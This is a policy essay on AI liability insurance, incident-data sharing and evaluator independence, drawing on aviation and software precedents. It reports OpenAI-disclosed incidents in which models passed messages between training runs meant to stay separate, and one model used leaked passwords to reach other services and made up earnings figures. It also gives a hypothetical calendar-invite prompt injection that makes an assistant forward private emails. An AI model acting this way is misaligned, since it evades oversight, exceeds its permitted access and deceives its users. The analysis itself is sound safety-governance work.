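An insurer also has little reason to prevent losses beyond what its policy covers. AIUC's policies cover losses of up to $50 million, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. CSIS reports that specialist AI cover is generally limited to $25 million to $50 million per customer. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports AIUC's own estimate that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion in direct damage. That is 2,000 times AIUC's $50 million limit, so a safeguard that halved the damage would not reduce the insurer's payout.

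The policy limit can matter in less extreme cases too. According to Neely, AIUC's premise is that a $20 coding agent can cause $200 million of damage. With a $50 million policy, the customer or the people harmed would bear three-quarters of that loss.

AIUC's founders accept that private insurers cannot cover the largest risks. They hope to start by insuring losses in the millions and cover larger ones as insurers gain confidence, with the government covering the worst cases. American nuclear power has a similar arrangement: plant operators must carry insurance, but the law caps their liability. AIUC-1 also includes checks for wider harms, such as whether a product could help someone commit cyberattacks. Kvist admitted that some buyers might think this excessive. An insurer whose policy did not cover such harms would have no financial reason to enforce those checks strictly.

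Insurers can also avoid losses by excluding a harm from the policy, which is usually cheaper than testing to find out how likely the harm is.

### Competition for premiums

Competition can make insurers too lenient, as it may have done with rating agencies, but a lenient insurer loses money. Suppose a developer will cause claims averaging $100,000 a year. Three insurers estimate this independently, with random errors that have a standard deviation of $20,000, and each charges what it estimates. If the developer buys the cheapest policy, it will pay about $83,000 a year on average, and its insurer will lose about $17,000.

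Rating shopping hurt investors, but the most optimistic insurer loses its own money, so it has a reason to improve its estimates. If claims are rare, though, it may take a long time to learn. Meanwhile, a competitor that asks for fewer safeguards can attract customers who find AIUC-1 too much work. Dattani said that insurers want to avoid requirements so demanding that nobody buys the insurance. That should discourage pointless rules, but it could also discourage useful ones that cost a lot.

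Cyber insurance is the closest precedent. Insurers began to exclude some computer-related losses from ordinary policies in the late 1990s, and a separate market for cyber policies grew in the 2010s. CSIS estimates that the market took roughly 20 years to mature. It argues that insurers never found a way to verify customers' security well enough to reduce the risk, not just price it.

CSIS also writes that insurers' requirements largely determined what companies did about cybersecurity during this period. Both claims can be true, because an insurer can require a safeguard without checking whether it works. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect AI insurance to grow like American cyber insurance, now a $16.6 billion business. Even if it does, a large and profitable market would not prove that insurers were testing AI systems well.

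### Required insurance instead of hired auditors

Several legislative proposals would have governments license private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to certify AI developers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay these bodies. It proposes mandatory liability insurance instead, so that whoever assesses a developer's risk has money at stake.

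Under this proposal, a developer would still choose and pay its insurer, but a lenient insurer would have to pay any resulting claims. That safeguard would disappear if developers could meet the requirement by setting up their own insurance companies, so the rules would have to forbid this.

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* defends IVOs. Fathom, a nonprofit that wrote model legislation for them, wants compulsory verification where a failure could be catastrophic. For other harms to people and property, it prefers a voluntary system with access to insurance as one of the rewards. It also concedes that a competitive market of verifiers suits the voluntary system better than the compulsory one. This partly answers the Institute's objection, though a single verifier paid by developers could still be too lenient.

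Insurance and verification may also work better together. CSIS recommends licensing IVOs because insurers cannot currently see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. On this view, an insurer would check the verifier's work because it had money at stake, without needing to employ its own AI testers.

Lawyers disagree about how effective insurance would be. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that it probably won't work without legal liability. If courts don't make a developer pay for a harm, its liability insurer doesn't have to pay either, so the insurer has no reason to prevent the harm. But Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability, which applies even when a company wasn't careless, could raise the cost of insurance enough to hurt the people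 the law was meant to protect.

*Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* takes a more favourable view, concluding that insurance improves incentives for developers with little capital. It acknowledges that requiring insurance would still leave gaps, such as simultaneous losses across many companies and developers too poor to pay for the harm they cause.

Insurers also do not sell enough cover for the largest developers. CSIS reports that OpenAI's cover is capped at roughly $300 million, while Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement out of its own funds. An insurance requirement that insurers could meet today would cover only part of what these companies might owe. A much higher requirement could stop the companies from operating or force the government to provide the cover.

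The computer scientist Timnit Gebru responded to AIUC's launch by saying that "there's no substitute to government regulation". Kvist agrees that governments should regulate the most serious risks. But AIUC would profit if insurance were required, so its staff's arguments for a requirement deserve the same scrutiny as a security company's warnings about attacks.

### What insurers know about AI losses

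Insurers can only put a sensible price on AI risk if they know how often AI systems fail and what the failures cost. At present they know very little. In September 2026 the research organisation RAND published a study of insurers' filings with regulators, lawsuits and public incident records. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, describes how its researchers, Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson, divided insurers into three groups:

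- Some exclude AI losses. Berkley filed an exclusion so broad that it would cover lawsuits over an executive's exaggerated claims about AI.
- Some expressly cover them. Munich Re, for example, insures against poor performance, hallucinations and bias, while AIUC and Armilla sell policies devoted to AI.
- Most have said nothing. Their policies neither include nor exclude AI losses, so customers may have to go to court to find out whether they are covered.

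An insurer can belong to different groups for different types of policy. RAND found no separate AI policies filed in the admitted market, where states license insurers and insurers generally file their policies with the state regulator. Specialists such as AIUC presumably sell their policies outside that market, where regulators see less of the terms.

Public records are a poor substitute for claims data. RAND found that 599 of 713 public incidents involving generative AI (84%) concerned misinformation and deepfakes. Of 249 lawsuits, 150 (60%) accused developers of violating intellectual property rights or training their models improperly. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, notes that companies that only use AI barely appear in these figures. Yet these companies are the likely customers for much of the new insurance. An insurer that wants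 to know how often an AI customer service agent promises refunds by mistake will learn almost nothing from the public data.

Private claims records are therefore especially valuable. Kvist expects AIUC to lose money at first while it gathers the data to price AI risks more precisely. AIUC will need to recover those losses, so it could end up with the strongest commercial reason of any evaluator to keep its records private.

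Until claims accumulate, AIUC has other sources of data. It keeps a database of real incidents and uses it to design its tests. Dattani also said that insurers can feed the results of attack tests into their pricing models, because they already know what a data leak or a court case costs. Insurers still have to guess how often anyone will try an attack, since the tests can only measure how often it works.

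Exclusions worsen the shortage of data on AI losses. A company that knows its policy excludes AI losses has little reason to report one to its insurer. CSIS, citing an April 2026 report in The Information, notes that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage. Insurers may learn of losses under policies that don't mention AI but record them as ordinary professional negligence or cybercrime, with nothing to show that AI was involved.

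### Insurers that pool their losses

Insurers in other lines of business share loss records even though they compete. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), now part of the data company Verisk, collects records of premiums and claims from many insurers. It combines them, adjusts for trends and unsettled claims, and sells the resulting estimates of average losses back to the industry. Each insurer then adds its own expenses and profit to set a price.

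Insurers pool their data because it gives them much more precise estimates than their own records do. Suppose 1% of AI policies lead to a claim each year. An insurer with 500 policies would typically see five claims, which is consistent with a true rate from about 0.3% to 2.3%. If ten such insurers combined their records, they would have about 50 claims and could narrow the range to between 0.7% and 1.3%. The smallest insurers gain the most. State regulators also require insurers to report statistics in many lines of business, so pooling is not entirely voluntary.

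Competitors who discuss prices and losses normally risk breaking antitrust law. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1944 that federal antitrust law applied to insurance, and Congress responded the next year with the McCarran-Ferguson Act. The Act exempts the business of insurance to the extent that states regulate it, though it does not protect boycotts, coercion or intimidation. Congress removed most of the exemption for health insurers in 2021 but still let them pool historical loss data.

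Pooling also has risks. A group of states accused ISO, which also writes standard policy wording, of conspiring with several insurers and reinsurers to restrict what ordinary liability policies covered. The Supreme Court allowed parts of the case to proceed in 1993. ISO's wording matters for AI too, because its forms appear in more than 80% of American property and casualty policies. In January 2026, it introduced optional exclusions for injury and damage caused by generative AI. RAND has no data on how many insurers have adopted them.

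An AI evaluator could not assume that the insurance exemption would cover it. Unlike an insurer that pools its claims, a company that only sells tests or guardrails is not engaged in the business of insurance. Pooled loss figures would help more with pricing than with safety. They might show that customer service agents cause twice as many claims as coding agents, but a developer would need details of individual failures to prevent similar ones.

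Pooling also requires insurers to record the same event in the same way. One insurer might classify an agent's mistaken payment as a software fault, while another might classify it as human error. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, AIUC asked for a common minimum standard for classifying AI incidents and near misses. Financial institutions would record what failed, how it failed, the consequences, how long it took to notice, which outside providers were involved, what limited the loss and what they did afterwards.

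This proposal would help with prevention as well as pricing. A bank that recorded which safeguard stopped a mistaken payment could help other banks choose safeguards. Records of shared providers would also show when a single model caused failures at several institutions. RAND warns that dependence on common models can cause many losses at once. An insurer that treated these losses as separate accidents would badly underestimate its risk.

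AIUC disclosed its commercial interest in outside assurance and asked for safeguards for confidential and personal data. It did not offer to publish its own insurance claims. As a newcomer with few claims, it has a lot to gain from other companies' records. If it later builds the largest collection of AI loss records, it will give up more by sharing and get less in return.

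## How can competitors be brought to share failure data?

Pooled insurance claims can show what failures cost, but preventing more of them requires details of how past failures happened. American airlines had no system for sharing such details with one another until after a crash in 1974. On December 1 of that year, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early on the way into Dulles Airport near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), a United crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountaintop. United told its own pilots but had no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

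United gained nothing from TWA's ignorance, so a reporting channel might have been enough to prevent the crash. An evaluator that sells protection gains when other companies don't know about failures, so it needs a reason to report them as well as a channel for doing so.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares nine reporting systems from safety-critical industries by features such as who reports, who receives the reports and whether reporters stay anonymous. For a commercial evaluator, it also matters who pays. The table compares four voluntary arrangements on these points, two in aviation and two in software.

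| Arrangement | Who reports | Who receives the report | Protection for the reporter | What becomes public | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) | Pilots, controllers, mechanics and other individuals | NASA | Anonymity and limited immunity from penalties | Selected reports, without names | The aviation regulator |
| Pooled airline data (ASIAS) | Airlines and other aviation organisations | MITRE | The regulator agrees not to use the data for enforcement | Mostly overall findings | The aviation regulator |
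| Numbered flaw records (CVE) | Software makers and researchers | The maker, or another body that can assign numbers | None from the record itself | A short description of each flaw | Mainly the US government |
| Disclosure after a fixed delay (Project Zero) | Google's researchers | The software's maker | None needed beyond Google's own lawyers | Full technical details | Google |

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

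The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates American aviation and can fine pilots or suspend their certificates. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that this power would discourage people from trusting a reporting system run by the FAA, so it asked NASA to run one. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days, and one may phone the reporter to clarify something. If the report describes an urgent hazard, NASA sends an alert to whoever can fix it. The analysts then remove everything that identifies the reporter, return the part of the form with the reporter's name as proof of submission, and destroy the original. The most useful reports go into a public database.

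The proof of submission is valuable because of a promise from the FAA. It may still find that the reporter broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- the person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it.

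Immunity works in aviation partly because individuals do the reporting. A pilot who reports a confusing taxiway might save their certificate, and their airline loses no sales. A guardrail vendor with a private collection of attacks has little fear of a penalty and would lose income by sharing it. Immunity could encourage a bank to report that its AI agent sent money to the wrong account, but it doesn't make hoarding attacks less profitable for the vendor.

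Reports to ASRS rose from about 400 a month in the early years to 8,841 a month in 2023. NASA has received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X marking a closed area that pilots could mistake for a taxiway. NASA also says ASRS contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential conversation during critical parts of a flight.

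These examples are good evidence that the system finds hazards, but NASA says the number of accidents it has prevented is unknowable. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that the agency does not verify the reports. The number of reports is also a poor measure of danger, since it fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. A charter safety foundation's review of similar reports from business aviation (ACSF, 2026) likewise concluded that the data can show where risk is concentrated but not how much it has changed.

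### What airlines pool

Airlines also share data as companies. Since 2007, the FAA's Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) has combined flight recordings, staff reports and other records from most American airlines. MITRE holds the data, so an airline can compare itself with the rest of the industry without seeing a named competitor's records. In 2016, NASA counted ASRS among 185 sources that the FAA and the industry used to monitor risk.

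A joint government and industry team reported that the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. Data pooling can explain little of this drop, because ASIAS, the aviation data-sharing program, began only near the end of that period, and airlines were also installing better equipment, such as systems that warn pilots of approaching terrain.

Collecting data does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board found records of 15,214 close encounters between helicopters and commercial planes there in just over three years. In 85 of them, the aircraft came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. These records showed the danger before the crash, but the FAA had not acted on them. A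 database of AI failures would need staff to look for such patterns and someone with the power to respond.

### Numbered flaws and fixed deadlines

Software companies have shared a common list of flaws since 1999. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme (CVE), which MITRE runs, gives each publicly known flaw a number and a short description of the affected product. A bank's security team can then tell whether warnings from two vendors concern the same flaw. The programme published more than 40,000 records in 2024. A company can use a record to warn users without including instructions for an attack. But the programme depends on government money, and in April 2025 its contract came within a day of expiring before the government extended it.

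A public record does not force a software maker to fix anything, so Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and its competitors' products, gives the maker 90 days to release a fix. If the maker meets this deadline, Project Zero normally waits another 30 days so that users can install the fix, then publishes the details. Otherwise, it usually publishes them without a fix.

Project Zero reported that makers fixed 93% of the 376 flaws it sent them under this deadline between 2019 and 2021. They took an average of 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. There was no comparison group, so they may have gotten faster for other reasons. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) provides better evidence. It found that a maker was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given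 moment after someone disclosed the flaw.

Fixing flaws faster does not always reduce attacks, because a fix can show attackers where the flaw was. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) found that attacks jumped after makers patched previously unknown flaws, then gradually declined. Ransbotham and colleagues' study, by contrast, linked disclosure through paid markets to fewer attacks. These studies support warning the maker first and giving users time to protect themselves, but neither tested flaws in AI models, and many of those flaws have no complete fix.

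### Who has to report AI incidents?

Governments have begun to require reports about AI, but mostly from developers and about serious harm. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. According to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, frontier developers, which train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

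The definition leaves out most of what an evaluator finds. It covers theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls in a way that materially increases such a risk. Deception during tests designed to provoke it does not count. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, amendments limited some categories to incidents that cause harm. A prompt that defeats a dozen companies' guardrails would therefore not normally be reportable until it caused serious harm.

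SB 53 doesn't require evaluators to report incidents, though they can use the confidential portal that Cal OES has opened to the public. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review anyone else's. According to CalMatters (2025), the law protects whistleblowers who assess these incidents at AI companies. That protection doesn't obviously extend to an outside evaluator's staff.

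Competitors will learn little from the reports submitted to California. Those reports are exempt from public records requests, and the office that receives them will publish only anonymised, combined information, in annual reports starting in 2027. The office must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security.

The European Union has two sets of reporting rules. Article 73 of its AI Act covers "serious incidents" involving high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. The Code of Practice, which AI companies can choose to sign, covers the most capable general-purpose models.

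| Rule | Who must report | Who receives the report | Usual deadline | Shorter deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Frontier developers | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | 24 hours for imminent danger, to an appropriate authority |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National authorities | 15 days | 10 days for a death; 2 days for widespread incidents or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
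| Code of Practice | Signatories with the most capable models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 15 days for serious harm | 10 days for a death; 5 days for a serious security breach; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

The AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Signing the code is one way to meet that duty. Article 73 was also due to apply from August 2026, but its practical effect depends on the rules for high-risk systems. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying those rules until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for products such as medical devices. Companies that deploy a high-risk system must also report serious incidents to its provider and the authorities.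 None of these rules applies to evaluators as such, but an evaluator that provides or deploys a high-risk system would have the same duties as anyone else.

Some worrying events fit no legal category. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* describes how AI agents filled a German wiki. The article says the code sets deadlines for security breaches and serious harms, but the incident was not clearly either. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks without saying anything.

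Lawmakers could widen the definition of a reportable incident. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues against making it too broad, because many minor reports could hide the serious ones, and would leave near misses to voluntary sharing. The Forum's members benefit from a narrow definition because they are the companies that would have to file the reports. Their concern is still reasonable, since the Aviation Safety Reporting System can handle more than 100,000 reports a year only because the FAA pays experienced staff to read them.

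### What developers share voluntarily

OpenAI published its voluntary reporting framework soon after the wiki incident. Any employee can flag a suspected case of misalignment for the safety teams to review, and can appeal to senior leaders if they disagree with a decision not to disclose it. Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI will take up to six business days to publish cases that are ready and up to twelve to publish those that need a minor investigation. Complex cases, generally those involving other companies, follow a slower track, and Curi reports that outside auditors will take part in reviewing them. Legal, security and responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the release of details on any track.

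The six reports that came with the framework show why other developers would want this information. In one case, research models used an internal software repository to pass messages between training runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. Another developer could check its own training runs for the same gap within a day. *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) describes another case, in which a model searched public code for leaked passwords to other companies' services, used one it found, and made up earnings figures when it still could not get the data.

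The deadlines are less strict than they look. OpenAI decides which track each case goes on, and the track most relevant to other companies is the slowest. One of the uploads in the six reports happened in October, about eleven months before publication. OpenAI says it observed the behaviour within the previous six months, so it may have noticed that upload months after it happened. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, told Curi that companies' voluntary efforts are good but depend only on their goodwill. OpenAI also wants Congress to pass national rules that include incident reporting.

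Developers privately share some failure data with one another. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's members signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The participants are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, such as to improve a safeguard or repair a known gap in a model's training. This rule is meant to stop companies from using a competitor's warning to build better products, though they may find it hard to keep their engineers from learning something useful.

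The Frontier Model Forum says that the first year of the agreement led to concrete safety and security improvements, but it gives no numbers, so outsiders cannot tell how many warnings the members exchanged. The group also leaves out evaluators, smaller developers and most companies that use AI, though it plans to admit more frontier developers. An evaluator that finds a flaw in all six members' models cannot warn them together through the agreement.

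Longpre and colleagues had proposed a broader system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). Researchers would describe flaws in a standard form and follow agreed rules for testing. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw, with legal protection for people who test in good faith. A shared coordination centre would pass each report to every company it might affect, so finders would not have to contact companies one by one, a burden that *FLARE-AI* also describes. Making reporting easier and safer should be enough to persuade many academics to report flaws, but not a vendor that profits from keeping them private.

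### A proposed national database

CSIS proposes that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) run a two-track incident database. Companies would voluntarily submit routine incidents in exchange for confidentiality and some protection from enforcement, as pilots do with the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). A new law would require reports of severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure, and would shield those reports from public records requests and legal discovery. Fathom, which promotes independent verification organisations, sponsored the study, but support for collecting incident data is much wider. AIUC, large insurers and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI have backed a voluntary NIST database, while Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who doubt that insurers can regulate AI, want compulsory collection.

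CSIS thinks the voluntary track could start without legislation. That would be quick, but the protection might be weak. Pilots trust ASRS because the FAA, which has the power to punish them, promised not to. NIST does not regulate AI companies and could not promise that a state attorney general or an injured customer would leave a reporting company alone. NIST would also need enough staff. In 2024 it fell thousands of records behind in analysing the software flaws in its database.

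Neither track would require an evaluator to submit a failure that it found in a test and that had harmed nobody. A scheme would have to pay evaluators to submit those failures.

### One failure in a staged scheme

Suppose an evaluator that also sells a guardrail tests a client's AI assistant and finds that an instruction hidden in a calendar invitation makes the assistant forward private emails. The attack works in 34 of 200 attempts (17%). It also works on assistants built on models from three developers. A neutral coordinator could release this information in stages.

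| Day | What the coordinator or evaluator releases | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The working attack and test results | The three developers and the coordinator |
| 7 | A notice that the flaw exists, with the publication date | Everyone |
| 14 | A restricted technical record, including ways to detect the attack | Approved developers, evaluators, deployers and guardrail vendors |
| 45 | A summary of the failure, how often it occurred and which safeguards stopped it | Everyone |
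| 90 | The attack itself, if developers have fixed the flaw | Everyone |

The 45-day wait matches the usual deadline at CERT, the software response team. The coordinator could keep the attack restricted after day 90 if no fix exists, but the summary would still come out on time, so a developer could not hide the failure by leaving it unfixed.

Client confidentiality can prevent an evaluator from warning others about a failure it found on a client's system, so the contract must include an exception for such warnings when it is signed, before testing begins. The contract excerpts OpenAI has published contain no such exception. The evaluator can protect the client by repeating the attack on publicly available models and leaving the client's name, emails and settings out of the report. If the flaw appears only in an unreleased model, this doesn't work, but the contract could allow a general warning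 about the type of attack that reveals nothing about the model.

Companies might stay out of a sharing scheme for fear of liability. If a developer receives a warning through the scheme, an injured customer could argue that it knew about the danger. A law could bar the shared report as evidence in court but still allow the company's own logs. Broader immunity would be a mistake, because a company could report a flaw, leave it unfixed and escape responsibility for the harm. The Aviation Safety Reporting System avoids this by excluding accidents and deliberate violations from its protections. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if taking part creates a separate duty to report to a regulator.

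Attackers could misuse some shared failure data. CSIS argues that most AI incidents are safer to share than software flaws, since knowing that a system invented a medical code does not help an attacker. That is true of ordinary mistakes, which could skip the restricted stages and go straight into a public summary. The calendar attack is more like a software flaw. Any company that receives it could leak it, and if each member has a 0.5% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one leak is 22% with 50 members and about 5% with ten. The coordinator could therefore give the working attack only to the few companies that need it to build a fix, and give the others just enough information to detect it.

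American antitrust authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A scheme for sharing AI failure data could follow the same approach by keeping prices, customers and launch dates out of its records. It should also admit new vendors on the same terms as established ones. Otherwise the largest guardrail sellers could use a shared collection of attacks to keep out smaller competitors that can't build their own.

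**Payment.** The coordinator could pay $60,000 to the first company to report a failure, slightly more than the $50,000 that made publication worthwhile in the worked example about secrecy. The evaluator in that example would earn about $6,700 in extra fees for each month it stayed silent. If a competitor had a 10% chance of reporting the same failure in any month, waiting a month would cost the evaluator an average of $9,000 in lost reward and reputation, so it should report immediately. At 5%, the average loss would be $4,500, and the evaluator would do better to wait. The scheme would therefore work best for failures that several companies are likely to find. Obscure ones would need higher rewards.

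Forty members each paying $30,000 a year could fund 20 such rewards, not counting staff costs. Members would get the technical record a month before the public got even a summary, which gives companies a reason to join instead of waiting for the free version. Small companies outside the scheme would be exposed for longer, so the coordinator might charge them little or nothing to join.

Companies would try to earn more from the scheme than their discoveries deserved. A vendor might split one attack into ten slightly different reports, or submit old attacks while keeping its best ones for its own guardrail. The coordinator could reduce this by paying only after another tester reproduces the failure, treating close variations as one report, and paying more when a flaw affects many systems. Finding out whether a vendor had kept something back would still require inspecting its private attack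 records.

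## Which rules keep a paid evaluator independent?

An inspector could find failures that an evaluator withheld by reading its private records, and could find that its reports were too lenient by repeating its tests. The best experiment on paid auditors took place in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants hired private auditors to measure their pollution. It combined repeat checks with two other remedies.

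### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2012) describe the two-year experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. According to 3ie, an organisation that funds studies of development programmes, it covered 473 plants in the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. In the control group, 240 plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. The other 233 entered a new system with three changes:

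- the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random;
- the auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool;
- independent agencies rechecked a random sample of the auditors' work.

In the second year, auditors in the new system also earned a bonus for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were typically higher. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%, according to 3ie. Plants in the new system also polluted less, presumably because their operators could no longer count on a clean report.

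These plants got all the changes at once, so nobody can tell which had the largest effect. Random assignment kept auditors from winning more work by pleasing a plant, and the central pool kept plants from refusing to pay for a harsh report. But an auditor with guaranteed work and a fixed fee could still save effort by inventing readings, which was risky mainly because of the repeat checks. Suppose inventing a reading saves an auditor $300 and getting caught costs $2,000 in lost work. Measuring honestly is then the better choice if the chance of getting caught is above 15%.

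Repeat checks alone might have produced most of the improvement, or they might have failed because plants could have replaced every honest auditor. Testing each combination of the three changes would have required eight groups of about 59 plants. The second-year bonus doesn't settle the question either, because by then the auditors also had a year's experience with the new system.

An AI evaluator's result is harder to recheck than a chimney reading. A second inspector can measure the same chimney against the same legal limit, but a developer may have changed its model since the first test, and evaluators have agreed on few limits for how a model may behave. The experiment also provides no evidence about hoarding failure data, because a pollution auditor earns nothing by being the only one who knows a reading.

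### Disclosure under AEF-1

Disclosure changes the least, since the evaluator keeps its other interests and only has to reveal them. The field's main standard is AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published on December 4, 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, and METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions that METR staff contributed to the standard. Evaluators therefore helped write the rules for their own work, which is a good reason to look for gaps in them, even though many professions do the same.

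AEF-1's section 2.2 requires that the developer under test "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation. The accompanying checklist covers, for example, whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or its direct competitors. Control by the developer violates the standard, but an evaluator can have most other ties if it discloses them.

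After Bak-Coleman's first article on evaluators' ties to the industry, people involved in the Forum pointed him to AEF-1. He replied in December 2026 with a list of its loopholes. He imagines an evaluator who co-founded the developer, gave his shares to his sister, who works there, and takes grants from the charity of their father, the developer's first investor. During the evaluation, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman says no specific question on the checklist would catch any of this.

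His main objections are these:

- **Recent employment.** The checklist asks only about current jobs. The scientific journal *PNAS* counts interests from the previous 48 months. A former OpenAI employee joined METR and worked on a risk report that covered OpenAI, and the report's AEF-1 checklist did not show the earlier job.
- **Job offers.** One evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic while assessing it, yet the checklist answer about simultaneous employment was "No".
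- **Competitor ownership.** Section 2.2 covers only the developer under test, so OpenAI could control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic.
- **Future access.** An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be gentle, and AEF-1 has no way to address this.

The general duty in section 2.4 partly covers these gaps, since an evaluator who hid a job offer could answer every checklist question truthfully and still break that rule. Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is the transparency section of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so METR disclosed more than the checklist required. But less scrupulous evaluators may disclose only what they are asked about, and extra questions would easily close the first three gaps.

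*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a disclosure template that includes how the client selected the auditor, how the auditor earns its money, and how much time and computing power the auditor had. A reader could then learn that a favourable report came from an underfunded three-day test.

If an evaluator discloses that it sells guardrails, readers learn that it has a motive to hoard failure data, but not which failures it has withheld. METR's Anthropic report gives readers more to go on because it includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. A commercial evaluator could similarly publish how many failures it found, how many it reported to the affected developers, and why it withheld the rest.

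### Bans and cooling-off periods

Disclosure may not be enough for some ties. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 2026 is stricter than AEF-1 on this point and would bar any frontier company, not only the one under test, from owning or governing an embedded evaluator. This would rule out the competitor-owned evaluator in Bak-Coleman's objection, but not an evaluator in which a competitor holds a small stake. The Forum also asks each company to admit several evaluators and let them say where they disagree, which would make one biased report easier to notice.

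*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) recommends mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. Auditors would at least have to disclose shares in a developer and income from selling it other services. The cooling-off periods would address job offers and recent employment, which AEF-1's checklist misses. The paper's many co-authors include staff of METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and AIUC, so this is another case of evaluators proposing rules for their own field.

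A cooling-off period after an evaluation makes a job offer from the developer less tempting because the evaluator has to wait to accept it. A cooling-off period before an evaluation gives old loyalties time to weaken, but former employees who still own shares would also have to sell them. These rules could exclude many qualified evaluators. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites research that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff and the evaluators they contract. A compromise would bar people only from assessing their recent employer and its direct competitors.

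Bak-Coleman cites a milder rule from medicine. Two American heart associations let a panel member with ties to a competing product discuss the affected recommendations but not vote on them. Similarly, Goodfire, which Anthropic has invested in, could analyse OpenAI's models while another assessor wrote the conclusions.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends rotating evaluators, because people who repeatedly assess the same company may become too familiar with it. But a new team needs time to learn the developer's systems, and developers release new models every few months. Rotating individual staff would lose less knowledge than replacing the whole organisation.

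Bans on ties to developers do little to stop evaluators from hoarding failure data. A firm could have no shares in, contracts with or former colleagues at any AI developer and still sell guardrails to banks, which would give it a strong reason to keep the new attacks it finds private.

### Separating tests from product sales

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act stops American auditors from selling certain services to the companies they audit. European law applies the same principle to large online platforms and to some AI systems.

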